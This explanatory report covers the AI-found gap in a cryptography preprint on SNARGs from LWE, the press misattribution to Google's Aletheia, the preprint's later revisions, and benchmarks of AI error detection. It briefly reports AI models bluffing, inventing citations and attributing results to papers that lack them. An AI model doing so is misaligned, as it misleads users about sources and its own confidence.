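Gemini Deep Think is Google's reasoning mode for hard problems. It explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, and more computing power lets it explore more of them. An advanced version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems perfectly. Feng and colleagues report that a version from January 2026 needed about a hundredth of the computing power to match its predecessor on 30 olympiad-style proof problems. Extra computing power also helped on PhD-level exercises, but accuracy there remained much lower. Mathematicians who assessed the model found that mistakes and hallucinations limited its use for longer research arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing power would not be enough, and they built Aletheia on top of Deep Think.

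The reviewer seems more closely related to a tool that Google built for checking papers. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff described this tool in Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* on 15 December 2025, eleven days before the preprint reached the archive. The tool gave authors feedback on papers they planned to submit to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In the case study, Woodruff and colleagues write that Google had recently used the same approach for this feedback, but they do not claim that the same software reviewed the preprint.

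Woodruff has continued to present the two projects together. His abstract for a seminar at UMass Amherst describes the case studies and the STOC feedback system as uses of the same Gemini-based models. The abstract of a June 2026 talk on the paper by Woodruff and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, calls the STOC tools "strong mathematical verifiers" and attributes the case studies to "variants of such models". Google publicly named the STOC system Paper Assistant Tool in May 2026. These descriptions connect the cryptography review to work on checking papers, whereas Google built Aletheia to solve mathematical problems.

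### How Aletheia works

Aletheia has three parts, which Feng and colleagues call subagents: a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Each makes its own series of calls to an underlying Gemini model. The generator writes a candidate solution to a problem, and the verifier checks it for flaws. If the verifier finds none, the solution becomes the final output. If it finds minor flaws, the reviser repairs the solution and returns it to the verifier. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The process also ends if the number of attempts reaches a preset limit.

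Aletheia writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Other Google systems, such as AlphaProof, write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, but Aletheia's verifier is itself a language model and can approve a wrong proof. The verifier is still useful. Feng and colleagues observed that a model often recognizes flaws it missed while writing if it sees the finished answer without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it does not know the answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its conclusion.

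Because of the verifier, Aletheia can also return no solution. Feng and colleagues consider this ability to admit failure a key feature because it saved their human collaborators time. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. On the 30 olympiad-style problems, it answered 29 and scored 98.3% on those 29.

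Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the underlying model sometimes supported a proof by citing a paper that did not exist. Feng and colleagues found that adding search was not enough and that they had to train the model extensively to use it. After that, the model invented fewer papers, but it still attributed results to real papers that did not contain them. For example, it cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that is not in it. Adding a Python interpreter helped only marginally.

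The cryptography review has an obvious family resemblance to this cycle. In both, a Gemini model produces mathematical text, criticism follows, and the system revises the text. Both also allow for an incomplete result, through the "partial progress" label in one case and the option of giving up in the other. Aletheia's verifier even does much the same job as the cryptography reviewer, since it reads a proof and looks for mistakes. The differences are in what each system starts from and how its cycle runs:

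| | Review of the preprint | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A finished paper by human authors | A problem to solve |
| Output | A list of errors and suggested improvements | A solution, or none |
| Text under criticism | The model's own review | The system's own solution |
| Critic | The same model, following one prompt | A separate verifier |
| Rounds | Two rounds of criticism, fixed in advance | Repeated until approval or a preset limit |
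| Web search | None reported | Google Search and web browsing |

The quality of the finding does not identify the system either, because Gemini Deep Think can do a good part of Aletheia's work alone. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think, without Aletheia's three-part structure, the prompts behind five research papers to which AI had contributed. It reproduced the AI's contribution satisfactorily for three of them, using comparable total computing power.

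### Why the credit does not belong to Aletheia

Woodruff and colleagues call the work of Feng and colleagues, who built Aletheia, "concurrent and independent". This is the most direct evidence that the cryptography review did not use Aletheia, because it comes from the people who ran the review. They could hardly have called that work independent if they had used Aletheia.

The paper on Aletheia, by Feng and colleagues, is consistent with this, since it never mentions the preprint or its error. Its table of all the AI-assisted mathematics results in the work, from solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős to contributions to several research papers, does not include the cryptography case. That absence would be weak evidence on its own, because a table of new results might not include an error in someone else's paper. But Feng and colleagues also cite Woodruff's collection under related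 work, as an example of AI-assisted research in neighbouring fields. The abstract of their March 2026 revision does not claim the finding either.

In their joint announcement of 11 February 2026, Luong and Mirrokni also treat Aletheia and the discovery of the cryptography error separately. They first introduce Aletheia and list its results, which do not include the error. They then mention the identification of errors when describing "the second paper", by Woodruff and colleagues, and refer readers to the section on SNARGs. Their acknowledgements list 28 authors for the Aletheia paper and 37 for the collection of case studies, and no name appears on both lists.

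The two projects were connected, however. Luong and Mirrokni led the overall research directions, with technical expertise from Tony Feng on one project and Woodruff on the other, and they write that the second paper "builds on similar agentic reasoning ideas". The teams soon published together. The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) names Woodruff, Javanmard and Mirrokni as co-authors of *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, a paper on Aletheia's attempts at a set of research-level problems. Aletheia and the cryptography reviewer share a model family, some ideas and, later, some authors, but this is not evidence that Aletheia reviewed the preprint, and every first-hand document indicates that it did not.

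Feng and colleagues measured how often Aletheia answers a problem and how often its answers are right. These figures do not describe the system that found the gap in the cryptography preprint, because that system was not Aletheia. Google's case study gives no comparable measurements for it.

### How the press came to credit Aletheia

The confusion seems to have started with the joint announcement. On 10 February, the day before the announcement, Mohnblatt wrote about the case from the paper by Woodruff and colleagues and credited Gemini. Luong and Mirrokni then presented both papers in one post, under a title that names only Deep Think. Aletheia is the only system in the post with a distinctive name, and a flowchart shows its cycle of checking and revising, so a hurried reader could easily credit it with everything described afterward.

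The Decoder opened its article by crediting Aletheia with three achievements: writing a mathematics paper, disproving a ten-year-old conjecture and catching the cryptography error. Only the first was Aletheia's work. The conjecture concerned an algorithm that assigns items as they arrive one by one, and its refutation appears in the same collection by Woodruff and co-authors as the cryptography case. Researchers gave a model the paper containing the conjecture and asked it to find and solve an open question. In a single output, the model produced a counterexample with three items and two recipients. The collection's account of this result does not mention Aletheia or its three-part cycle.

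The body of the article is more accurate than its opening. It explains that Google published two papers, associates Aletheia with the first, and says only that "the model" identified the cryptography error. A reader who finishes the article could work out that the opening merged the two projects, but someone who reads only the opening would credit the wrong system. The opening also says Aletheia did all three things "independently". That fits the mathematics paper, for which the AI produced all the mathematical content, better than it fits the review, which depended on a prompt that people designed and on experts who separated the gap from the noise in the model's output.

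The Decoder's article carries no correction, and Google does not appear to have issued one or to have named the exact model since. Google's papers had distinguished the two projects before the article appeared. The most precise attribution they support is to an internal Gemini model, probably an advanced version of Deep Think, using the review prompt from Woodruff and his colleagues.

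## How the error was confirmed and what "missed by experts" means

According to Woodruff and colleagues, the Google team first shared the model's full critique with Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who examined it and the preprint and concluded that the model was right and the flaw was fatal. Google then told Guan and Yogev, who wrote the preprint. They agreed that the gap was a significant error and added a note in red to the preprint saying that the proof of the main theorem had a gap.

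Jain and Jin checked the finding before Guan and Yogev heard of it, so if the model had been wrong, only Jain and Jin would have lost time. The finding was also harder to dismiss than unchecked output from a language model, because two specialists already supported it.

### Jain's and Jin's own work

Both reviewers had worked on problems close to the one the preprint claimed to solve. Jain, of Carnegie Mellon University, is an expert on indistinguishability obfuscation, the tool behind the Sahai–Waters SNARG. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an obfuscator from the sub-exponential hardness of four well-studied problems, including LWE. Earlier proposals had relied on heuristics or newly conjectured assumptions.

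Few people were better qualified to judge the proof than Jin, of Northeastern University, who had worked on almost exactly the same question. The preprint was originally titled *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, and Jin had written *SNARGs for P from LWE* with Arka Rai Choudhuri and Abhishek Jain, a paper that Guan and Yogev cite. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly without being given a witness. Jin and colleagues later used LWE to cover part of NP. In *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (2024), Jin, Kalai and colleagues then built a candidate SNARG for every NP problem from fully homomorphic encryption and batch arguments, which are short proofs of many statements at once.

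The two were from outside Google, but Jain had a connection to the people running the experiment through Carnegie Mellon, where Woodruff also holds a post. This is no reason to doubt Jain's judgement.

### What the testimony is worth

Guan and Yogev agreed that the gap is real, even though this meant losing their main theorem, and their agreement is the best evidence for it. They knew the construction better than anyone, so they were the most likely to find a short repair if one existed, and Guan said publicly that they did not know of one. A footnote in the collection makes contributors responsible for the correctness of the sections they wrote, so Guan and Yogev are responsible for the statement that their proof failed.

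Their authorship is weaker evidence for the rest of the section, because nothing suggests that they watched Google run the model or took part in Jain and Jin's review. The section is also written from Google's point of view. It describes how "we" informed Guan and Yogev, even though they helped write it, so a reader can't tell which sentences are theirs.

The reviewers' verdict is less well documented. Woodruff and colleagues paraphrase Jain and Jin's judgement without quoting them. Neither reviewer is an author of the collection, and neither appears to have published an account of the review.

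Woodruff and colleagues call this an "independent review", but Jain and Jin had seen the model's critique, and checking a flaw already pointed out is much easier than finding it. This hardly matters for whether the gap exists, since an expert can settle that by comparing two passages of the preprint. Deciding whether the flaw is fatal takes more judgement, because the reviewer has to consider whether a different argument could save the theorem, and someone who has just read a confident critique may stop looking too early. The preprint authors' own failure to find a repair is therefore stronger evidence that the flaw is fatal than the reviewers' verdict.

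The review says nothing about whether Jain and Jin would have found the gap without help.

The acknowledgements of an early-2026 version of the preprint give some evidence of Jin's involvement outside Google's account. Guan and Yogev thank Jin and Ignacio Manzur for "meticulous feedback on an earlier draft", but do not mention Google, Gemini or Aayush Jain. This confirms that Jin read the work closely, but it is unclear when. The "earlier draft" could be the version posted in December, in which case the feedback may be the review that Google requested. It could also be a draft circulated before the posting, in which case Jin, and perhaps Manzur, would be among the experts who missed the gap on a first reading.

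### From the posting to the announcement of the bug

The archive received the preprint on 26 December 2025, and according to Mohnblatt, Guan announced the bug a few days after she announced the result. Woodruff and colleagues do not date any of the steps in between. If Guan and Yogev learned of the bug from Google, as the case study implies, then the model's review, Jain and Jin's assessment and the authors' concession all happened within those few days. Conference referees usually take weeks or months to judge a paper of this kind.

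Woodruff and colleagues disclosed the model's role in their collection, released in early February 2026, more than a month after the preprint reached the archive. Mohnblatt, who works in this field and had followed the case, thought the story had ended when Guan and Yogev revised their paper. He then came across Google's collection by chance, noticed their names among its authors and learned that Gemini had found the bug. Guan may have mentioned the model earlier somewhere Mohnblatt did not see, but Mohnblatt's surprise suggests that its role was not common knowledge.

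### Who had missed the error

Woodruff and colleagues write in their introduction that the inconsistency "had escaped initial human review", but they do not say who carried out this review. The Decoder made a stronger claim. Its article opens by saying that the AI found an error that "cryptography experts had missed", and later says that human reviewers overlooked it "during initial peer review".

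In peer review, a journal or conference normally sends a paper to referees and considers their reports before deciding whether to accept it. There is no sign that this had happened. The archive does not referee papers, and it lists this one as a "Preprint", whereas it lists the LWE paper by Jin and colleagues as "Published elsewhere", at STOC 2024. The preprint listing does not rule out that Guan and Yogev had submitted their paper to a conference before posting it, but nobody has reported a submission or a referee's verdict. The Decoder's phrase looks like a loose paraphrase of Google's "initial human review".

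Two experts, Guan and Yogev, certainly missed the error in their own preprint. Yogev is a specialist in the construction that the preprint adapted. He and Alessandro Chiesa wrote *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs* and a book on building cryptographic proofs from hash functions, both of which are in the preprint's bibliography. Guan and Yogev had written both the definition and the construction that failed to meet it. Authors are poorly placed to notice this kind of mismatch because they know what they meant by a definition and may read that meaning into the text.

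Other experts had contact with the work, but it is not clear how much of the proof they saw. In the early-2026 version, Guan and Yogev thank Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan for discussions of fully homomorphic encryption, Karthik C. S. and Dor Minzer for discussions of the notion of a shadow PCP, and Gal Arnon and Ariel Gabizon for feedback. Someone can discuss the idea of a shadow at length without comparing the formal definition with the construction, and some of these conversations may have happened after the bug was found. Karthik C. S. is also an author of a different part of Google's collection.

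Beyond this circle, there is no record of who read the preprint in its first days. The celebrations that Mohnblatt recalls are weak evidence that people read the whole paper, because people can celebrate a theorem after reading only the abstract. The paper reached the archive on the day after Christmas, when many academics are on holiday. Some of the best-qualified readers were also finishing a competing paper. Devadas and colleagues, a group that includes three of Jin's regular co-authors, submitted their own conditional construction of a SNARG for NP to the archive on 3 January 2026.

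No source reports that anyone else found the gap independently. This counts little against human readers, because they had only a few days before Guan announced the bug, and nobody knows how many had started to check the proof. Mohnblatt's description of a bug "that humans missed" is therefore accurate for the authors, and possibly for a few readers of their drafts. The evidence does not show that cryptographers as a group had examined the proof and accepted it.

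### How readers caught the error in Chen's algorithm

A case from 2024 gives some idea of how long cryptographers need to find a fatal error in an important preprint. On 10 April, Chen (2024) announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE that applied only when the modulus was sufficiently large compared with the noise. Combined with Regev's reduction, it would also have estimated the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. Nobody knew of an efficient quantum algorithm that could do this to within any polynomial factor.

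Six days later, Shmueli (2024) posted a short note pointing to an error in the paper. On 18 April, eight days after posting the paper, Chen withdrew the claim in a notice added to his abstract, because Step 9 of the algorithm had a bug that he did not know how to fix. He thanked Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, who had independently found the bug that day. The notice, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), does not mention Shmueli, so the earlier note may have concerned a different mistake.

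The two errors are similar because each paper's argument relied on a property that its construction did not have. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* explains that Chen wrongly believed a wave function in his algorithm was periodic, meaning that it repeated at regular intervals.

Schneier ends his essay by cheering for "peer review", although no journal or conference had organized the checking of Chen's preprint. The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* more carefully calls it "informal peer-review". If The Decoder meant the term in this loose sense, its statement about the SNARG preprint is easier to defend but much weaker. Informal review took eight days to expose the fatal bug in Chen's paper, so a reporter writing after the first few days could have said that experts had missed that error too.

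Chen's paper also attracted far more urgent attention. It appeared on the first day of a conference about the new American standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, several of which depend on lattice problems. Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, recalls that cryptographers around the world dropped their work to read it. Even so, few of them could judge it. The cryptographer Matthew Green said that he was not an expert in lattices and quantum algorithms and left the evaluation to those who were (*A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2024). Guan and Yogev's preprint excited theorists but threatened no deployed system, so nobody needed to check it over the holidays. A few days without a human finding the error would therefore be weaker evidence against its readers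 than in Chen's case.

The confirmations also differed in how independent they were. Ivezic argues that two people's agreement carries weight when they reason separately and are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. Wu and Vidick met this standard because each found Chen's bug alone. Jain and Jin both started from one critique, so a persuasive mistake in it could have misled them both. Guan and Yogev's agreement reduces this worry, since they had a strong reason to look for such a mistake.

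Wu and Vidick's discovery shows that human readers could find the error in Chen's paper unaided. Readers of Guan and Yogev's paper never had a comparable chance, because they had little reason to keep looking for the bug once Guan had announced it.

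## What happened to the preprint and to the open question

Guan presented the result on X on 29 December 2025 and announced the bug on 2 January 2026, a week after the archive received the preprint. On 20 January she posted about a revised paper that no longer claimed a SNARG from LWE. Mohnblatt links to these posts without dating them, so the dates here come from the post numbers, which encode the time of posting.

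The archive dates the last of eight revisions to 27 September 2026. Four stages of the paper are publicly known:

| Date | Title | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | *SNARGs for NP from LWE* | A SNARG for all of NP from sub-exponential LWE alone |
| Probably early January 2026 | Apparently unchanged | The same claim, with a note in red about the gap |
| Probably 20 January 2026 | *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* | A SNARG for all of NP from indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and LWE, both sub-exponentially secure |
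| 27 September 2026 | *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* | A SNARG for all of NP from LWE and function vector commitments for all polynomial-size circuits |

The two January dates are inferences. Woodruff and colleagues describe the red note without dating it, and Guan and Yogev presumably added it around the time of the announcement. The first retitled version must be later than 3 January, because it cites the paper by Devadas and colleagues, which the archive received that day. By 10 February Mohnblatt was already calling the LWE title the original one. The present title may be older than the September revision.

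In Google's paper, Woodruff and colleagues end their account with the red note, although the retitled version had probably replaced it by February. They do not mention that Guan and Yogev kept most of their framework and used it to prove a different theorem.

### From LWE alone to LWE and a commitment

In the January version, Guan and Yogev rebuilt the paper around a conditional theorem. It assumes that LWE is sub-exponentially hard, and that some family of functions has a function vector commitment and includes a function that computes the shadow of a PCP for 3SAT. Under these assumptions, 3SAT and every other problem in NP have non-adaptively sound SNARGs. A hash function based on LWE replaces Micali's random oracle.

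A second theorem meets both requirements. Every NP problem has a PCP with a shadow that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, and this part needs no unproved assumption. But the commitment for such circuits requires both iO and LWE.

By September, Guan and Yogev had revised their main theorem to assume a function vector commitment for P/poly, the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits compute, as well as LWE. They still construct such a commitment from what their abstract calls "strong assumptions", but only to show that one can exist. The abstract does not name these assumptions, which presumably still include iO.

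The new wording makes it clearer that the missing step is building the commitment from LWE, which would prove the theorem in the preprint's first title. The September version also narrows the task, because its shadow functions lie in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The January theorem requires a commitment only for a family that contains the shadow function. If that theorem still holds in the same form, the SNARG would need a commitment only for NC, not for all polynomial-size circuits.

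### The revised consistency property

Where the original definition required identical shadows, the January definition compares the decider's verdicts:

D(x, F(x, Π; γ), ρ) = D(x, F(x, Π′; γ), ρ)

This must hold for every γ and every ρ, provided that Π and Π′ agree at the positions the verifier reads when its randomness is ρ.

The block shadow described earlier, a list of 1,000 verdicts on 1,000 blocks, fails the original condition but meets the revised one. Suppose two strings agree wherever the verifier reads for block 7, but one passes the test for block 412 and the other fails it. Their shadows differ at entry 412, so the original condition fails. A decider that receives block 7 reads only entry 7, which is the same in both shadows, so the revised condition holds. It holds without exception because F uses no randomness here and there are no bad values of γ.

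The original condition, read literally as Woodruff and colleagues report it, may have been incompatible with correctness. Neither they nor Guan and Yogev make this point. Suppose two of the verifier's tests read no positions in common. Then for any two strings A and B, a third string can match A where the first test reads and B where the second test reads. The condition would require this third string to have the same shadow as A and the same shadow as B, so A and B would have the same shadow. Every string would therefore have the same shadow, and the decider could not tell which strings the verifier accepts. This argument may fail if the preprint's definition contained a qualification that Google's summary leaves out.

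The new shadow also makes the broken part of the soundness proof unnecessary. In the January version, Guan and Yogev bound a cheater's chance of success by a sum of five terms:

ε ≤ ε_hide + ε_bind + ε_hash + ε_c + ε_c · 2ʳ · ε′_hide

The first three terms are the chances that the cheater notices which function the parameters contain, breaks the commitment's binding, or makes the hash function output a bad question. The last two terms cover cases where the verifier accepts although the decider predicted a rejection. In those two terms, r is the number of bits in γ, and ε′_hide is the hiding error against a more powerful adversary that can try every γ. Only this part of the proof uses consistency. The block shadow's decider is never wrong, so ε_c is zero and the last two terms disappear. Guan and Yogev keep the consistency condition because their general theorem also allows shadows that use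 randomness.

### What the repair costs

In the new commitment, the prover has to give a short proof that the same string produced both the opened values and the encrypted shadow. This is an NP statement with the whole string as its witness, so building the commitment this way requires a SNARG for NP, which is what Guan and Yogev set out to construct. They use an existing one by Brent Waters and David Wu, based on sub-exponentially secure iO and one-way functions.

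Considered only as a SNARG, the new construction is worse than the Waters–Wu SNARG it contains. The Waters–Wu SNARG is adaptively sound, and its proof length depends only on the security parameter. The new one is only non-adaptively sound, and its proofs grow roughly with √n, where n is the number of variables in the 3SAT formula.

The square root comes from splitting the values of ρ into blocks. The proof has to contain the encrypted shadow, which has one bit per block, and the opened values, whose number grows with block size. With 1,000,000 values of ρ, 100 blocks would give a shadow of only 100 bits, but the verifier would have to check 10,000 values of ρ at once. Using 1,000 blocks of 1,000 values balances the two. In the PCP that Guan and Yogev start from, ρ has only slightly more than n values, so the number of blocks and the size of each block balance near √n.

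The binding is also weaker than the word "statistical" implies. The inner SNARG is only an argument, so a prover with unlimited computing power could defeat it. The formal definition in the January version therefore covers only provers of limited size, although the overview mentions an unbounded one.

Guan and Yogev do not explain why the original commitment needed only LWE, but their January text seems to contain remnants of the older design. It defines Merkle trees and LWE-based batch arguments, which the new construction does not use, and once describes the shadow function as "tree-computable". The original commitment may therefore have computed the shadow step by step up a hash tree and used a batch argument to prove each step correct. Each step would involve little data, so LWE-based tools would be enough. The block shadow does not fit this pattern, because a single verdict can depend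 on values scattered across the whole string. If this reading is right, the new shadow avoided the consistency problem but needed a commitment for more general functions, which nobody could build from LWE.

The change also gives up resistance to quantum computers, which is one of the reasons to use LWE. The known obfuscators based on well-studied assumptions also rely on elliptic-curve pairings, which a large quantum computer could break.

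### What survived

The revised paper contains a security proof for one instance of Micali's construction with a concrete hash function in place of the random oracle. Guan and Yogev call it the first such proof. They acknowledge that SNARGs from iO already existed, but argue that using one inside the commitment does not make the result trivial, because the earlier SNARGs did not follow Micali's design.

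Its main consequence is to rule out an attack that works against every choice of PCP, commitment and hash function. The attack by Bartusek and co-authors depends on a specially built hash function for the tree, so it left open whether such a universal attack exists. A single secure instance is enough to exclude one, even if that instance is far too slow to run.

This exclusion depends on the same assumptions as the security proof, so it would no longer be justified if iO or LWE turned out to be insecure. It also does not extend to other instances. Systems in use rely on ordinary Merkle trees and standard hash functions, and Guan and Yogev's proof does not rule out attacks on those systems.

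### Practical consequences

No public account mentions a deployed system that relied on the original claim. The practical uses that Woodruff and colleagues describe apply to SNARGs in general. Systems that already did these things used other constructions, so the gap did not affect them. The bug was announced only a week after the preprint reached the archive, which left little time for anyone to build on the preprint.

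The construction was probably far from practical anyway. For the LWE-based batch arguments, the January version gives an upper bound on proof length of order m + λ¹⁰, where m is the witness length and λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, a common choice, λ¹⁰ is about 10²¹. The bound is crude, and actual proofs might be much shorter, but such an estimate is no use for planning a product. The construction's failure mattered to theory because cryptographers had briefly believed that a decades-old question was settled.

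The error was in a proof that used LWE, so the episode did not weaken LWE either. Later AI discoveries have not overturned the LWE assumption. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but wrote that the American post-quantum standards, several of which rely on lattice problems, are unaffected.

### SNARGs for NP from LWE at the end of 2026

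Nobody appears to have published a SNARG for all of NP from LWE alone by early December 2026. AI systems solved many old problems in theoretical computer science that autumn, so a question that was open in June could have been solved since. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists results that OpenAI released in October. It includes 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, but none of their titles is about SNARGs. In their September abstract, Guan and Yogev still treat weaker assumptions as a target.

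LWE alone is enough for some NP problems. Jin and colleagues give the decisional Diffie–Hellman language as an example. Each statement in it takes the elements g, gᵃ and gᵇ of an algebraic group and asserts that a fourth element is gᵃᵇ. Their SNARG can prove such statements because the false ones have short refutations. Every known construction for all of NP needs more than LWE.

Devadas and colleagues come closest to the original claim. Besides LWE, they need only a conjecture about polynomials with real coefficients. It concerns certificates that one polynomial belongs to the ideal generated by others, which means that it is a combination of them. For example, with f₁ = x − y and f₂ = y − 3, the identity

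x − 3 = 1·f₁ + 1·f₂

certifies that x − 3 is such a combination, and the multipliers have coefficients that add up to 2. The conjecture is that, for one specific ideal, a certificate exists whose coefficients are not too large in total. Devadas and colleagues emphasize that this is not an assumption about what computers can feasibly do. A mathematician, or an AI system, could therefore settle it with an ordinary proof. A proof of the conjecture would leave LWE as the only assumption and give the theorem that Guan and Yogev had first claimed. A disproof would remove this argument for the scheme's soundness without showing that the scheme is insecure.

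The result by Hsieh and colleagues, which appeared at STOC 2026, needs more. The abstract in the cryptology archive mentions only their new assumption about unprovability, but the version that Hsieh and colleagues posted to a complexity theory archive lists three others:

- LWE.
- SXDH, an assumption about elliptic-curve pairings that quantum computers could break.
- prBPP = prP, which means roughly that efficient algorithms gain no essential power from random choices.

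Most complexity theorists believe the last of these, but nobody seems to have proved it. The October results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* include a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but that proof does not settle the question for polynomial-time algorithms in general.

The unprovability assumption concerns tautologies, formulas that are true for every setting of their variables. Some tautologies may be hard, meaning that they have no short proof in the logical system Extended Frege. Hsieh and colleagues assume that a certain weak theory of arithmetic cannot prove the correctness of any method for certifying that a tautology is hard. The assumption generalizes a result that Krajíček and Pudlák proved unconditionally in 1989, which is some evidence for it. Even a proof of the assumption would not yield a SNARG from LWE alone, because the scheme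 would still depend on SXDH and prBPP = prP.

There is also a lattice-based candidate for all of NP, but it relies on evasive LWE as well as plain LWE. Evasive LWE is a newer and stronger assumption, so this candidate does not answer the original question either.

Under the barrier that Chen and Jin proved, a SNARG from LWE alone would probably need either a long reference string or a security proof that uses the internal workings of the cheating program. Devadas and colleagues already use such a proof. The Guan–Yogev framework has a long reference string, because its parameters grow with the size of the statement. The barrier therefore does not rule out completing that framework with a commitment from LWE.

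## How reliably AI systems find errors in research papers

Mohnblatt ended his discussion of the case by asking whether the technique works reliably on a large sample of papers and what its false-positive rate is. Google has published neither figure for the model and prompt that found the gap in the SNARG preprint, so the available evidence concerns similar systems. Some of it comes from authors who tried Google's checking tool before a conference deadline, but tests on papers and proofs whose errors the testers already knew are more informative.

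### What authors thought of Google's tool

In November 2025, authors preparing papers for the STOC 2026 conference could use an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to check them for mathematical errors. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, Woodruff said the trial was optional and promised that the programme committee would not see the reviews.

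Google Research later reported that more than 80% of papers had opted in and that 97% of respondents found the feedback helpful. The 80% is a share of the papers submitted by the time the trial ended, so it may not describe the final pool. The 97% is a share of the respondents who let Google publish their feedback. Google Research gave the number of survey responses only as "over 100", but *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 124 and reports that 92.7% of respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful.

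None of these percentages measures accuracy. An author who receives twenty comments, one of which exposes a real bug, will probably call the feedback helpful even if the other nineteen are wrong. Authors also can't report errors that both they and the tool missed. Helpfulness and accuracy differed in the same survey, where only 55.8% of the STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

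About 14 respondents (11.6%) said the tool had found a substantive gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author described a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new or changed technical content to repair. Jayaram and colleagues consider 11.6% high, since reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full. The figure shows that the tool finds real errors, but it doesn't measure what share of all errors the tool finds.

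Google repeated the trial in January 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, where the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 survey responses in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps. In the retrospective, 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but Jayaram, Tyler and their co-authors give 90.7% for the same trial, based on 733 responses. Neither account explains the difference, which is another reason not to rely on the satisfaction figures.

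Two more machine-learning conferences have since offered the tool. NeurIPS (2026) kept the feedback private to authors, as the earlier conferences had. ICLR followed in September 2026. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues warn in their announcement, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, that the tool may flag correct statements as errors and miss actual flaws. The published survey results do not show how often it makes either mistake.

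### Recall and precision

Testers can measure a system's accuracy if they know where the errors are. Researchers usually report *recall*, the share of known errors that the system finds, and *precision*, the share of the errors it reports that are real.

A high recall means little unless we also know the precision. Suppose ten papers contain one error each, and a system raises 20 alarms, 6 of which each identify a different error. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/20, or 30%. Another system might raise 100 alarms and find 9 of the errors. Its recall would be 90%, but its precision would be only 9%, and someone would have to read 91 false alarms.

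### Tests on papers with known errors

Some tests use real errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gathered 91 from 83 papers in ten fields for a benchmark called SPOT. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected a specific theorem or lemma. They also used 16 proofs that AI had written for research-level problems and that expert referees had examined in detail. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's tool on the part of SPOT on equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science.

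Planting errors in existing papers is easier. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite passages of accepted machine-learning papers to invalidate a central claim. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted mathematical, factual, logical and experimental errors in papers from eight subject areas. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information a reader would need.

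Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured recall by planting 90 errors, and precision by checking 316 possible errors that their system had flagged in published AI papers.

The table gives the result of the best system in each test. A dash means that the test measured only recall.

| Test | Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21.1% | 6.1% |
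| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | 713 planted errors | 39.1% within ten guesses | — |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted errors; 316 alarms | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Barkallah and colleagues, May 2026 | 109 real errors in 100 mathematics papers | About 60% after eight runs | Low, with several unmatched alarms per paper |
| Barkallah and colleagues, May 2026 | 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs | 66% | 77% |
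| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real errors in 26 papers | 89.7% | — |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted errors from eight subject areas | 71.6% | — |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted errors in 10 papers | 71% | — |

Recall has clearly risen, but by less than comparing the first row with the later ones suggests. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, which the best model, OpenAI's o3, could not detect at all. On equations and proofs, o3 already found 62.6% of the errors in 2025, counting an error as found if any of four runs caught it. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more generous grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

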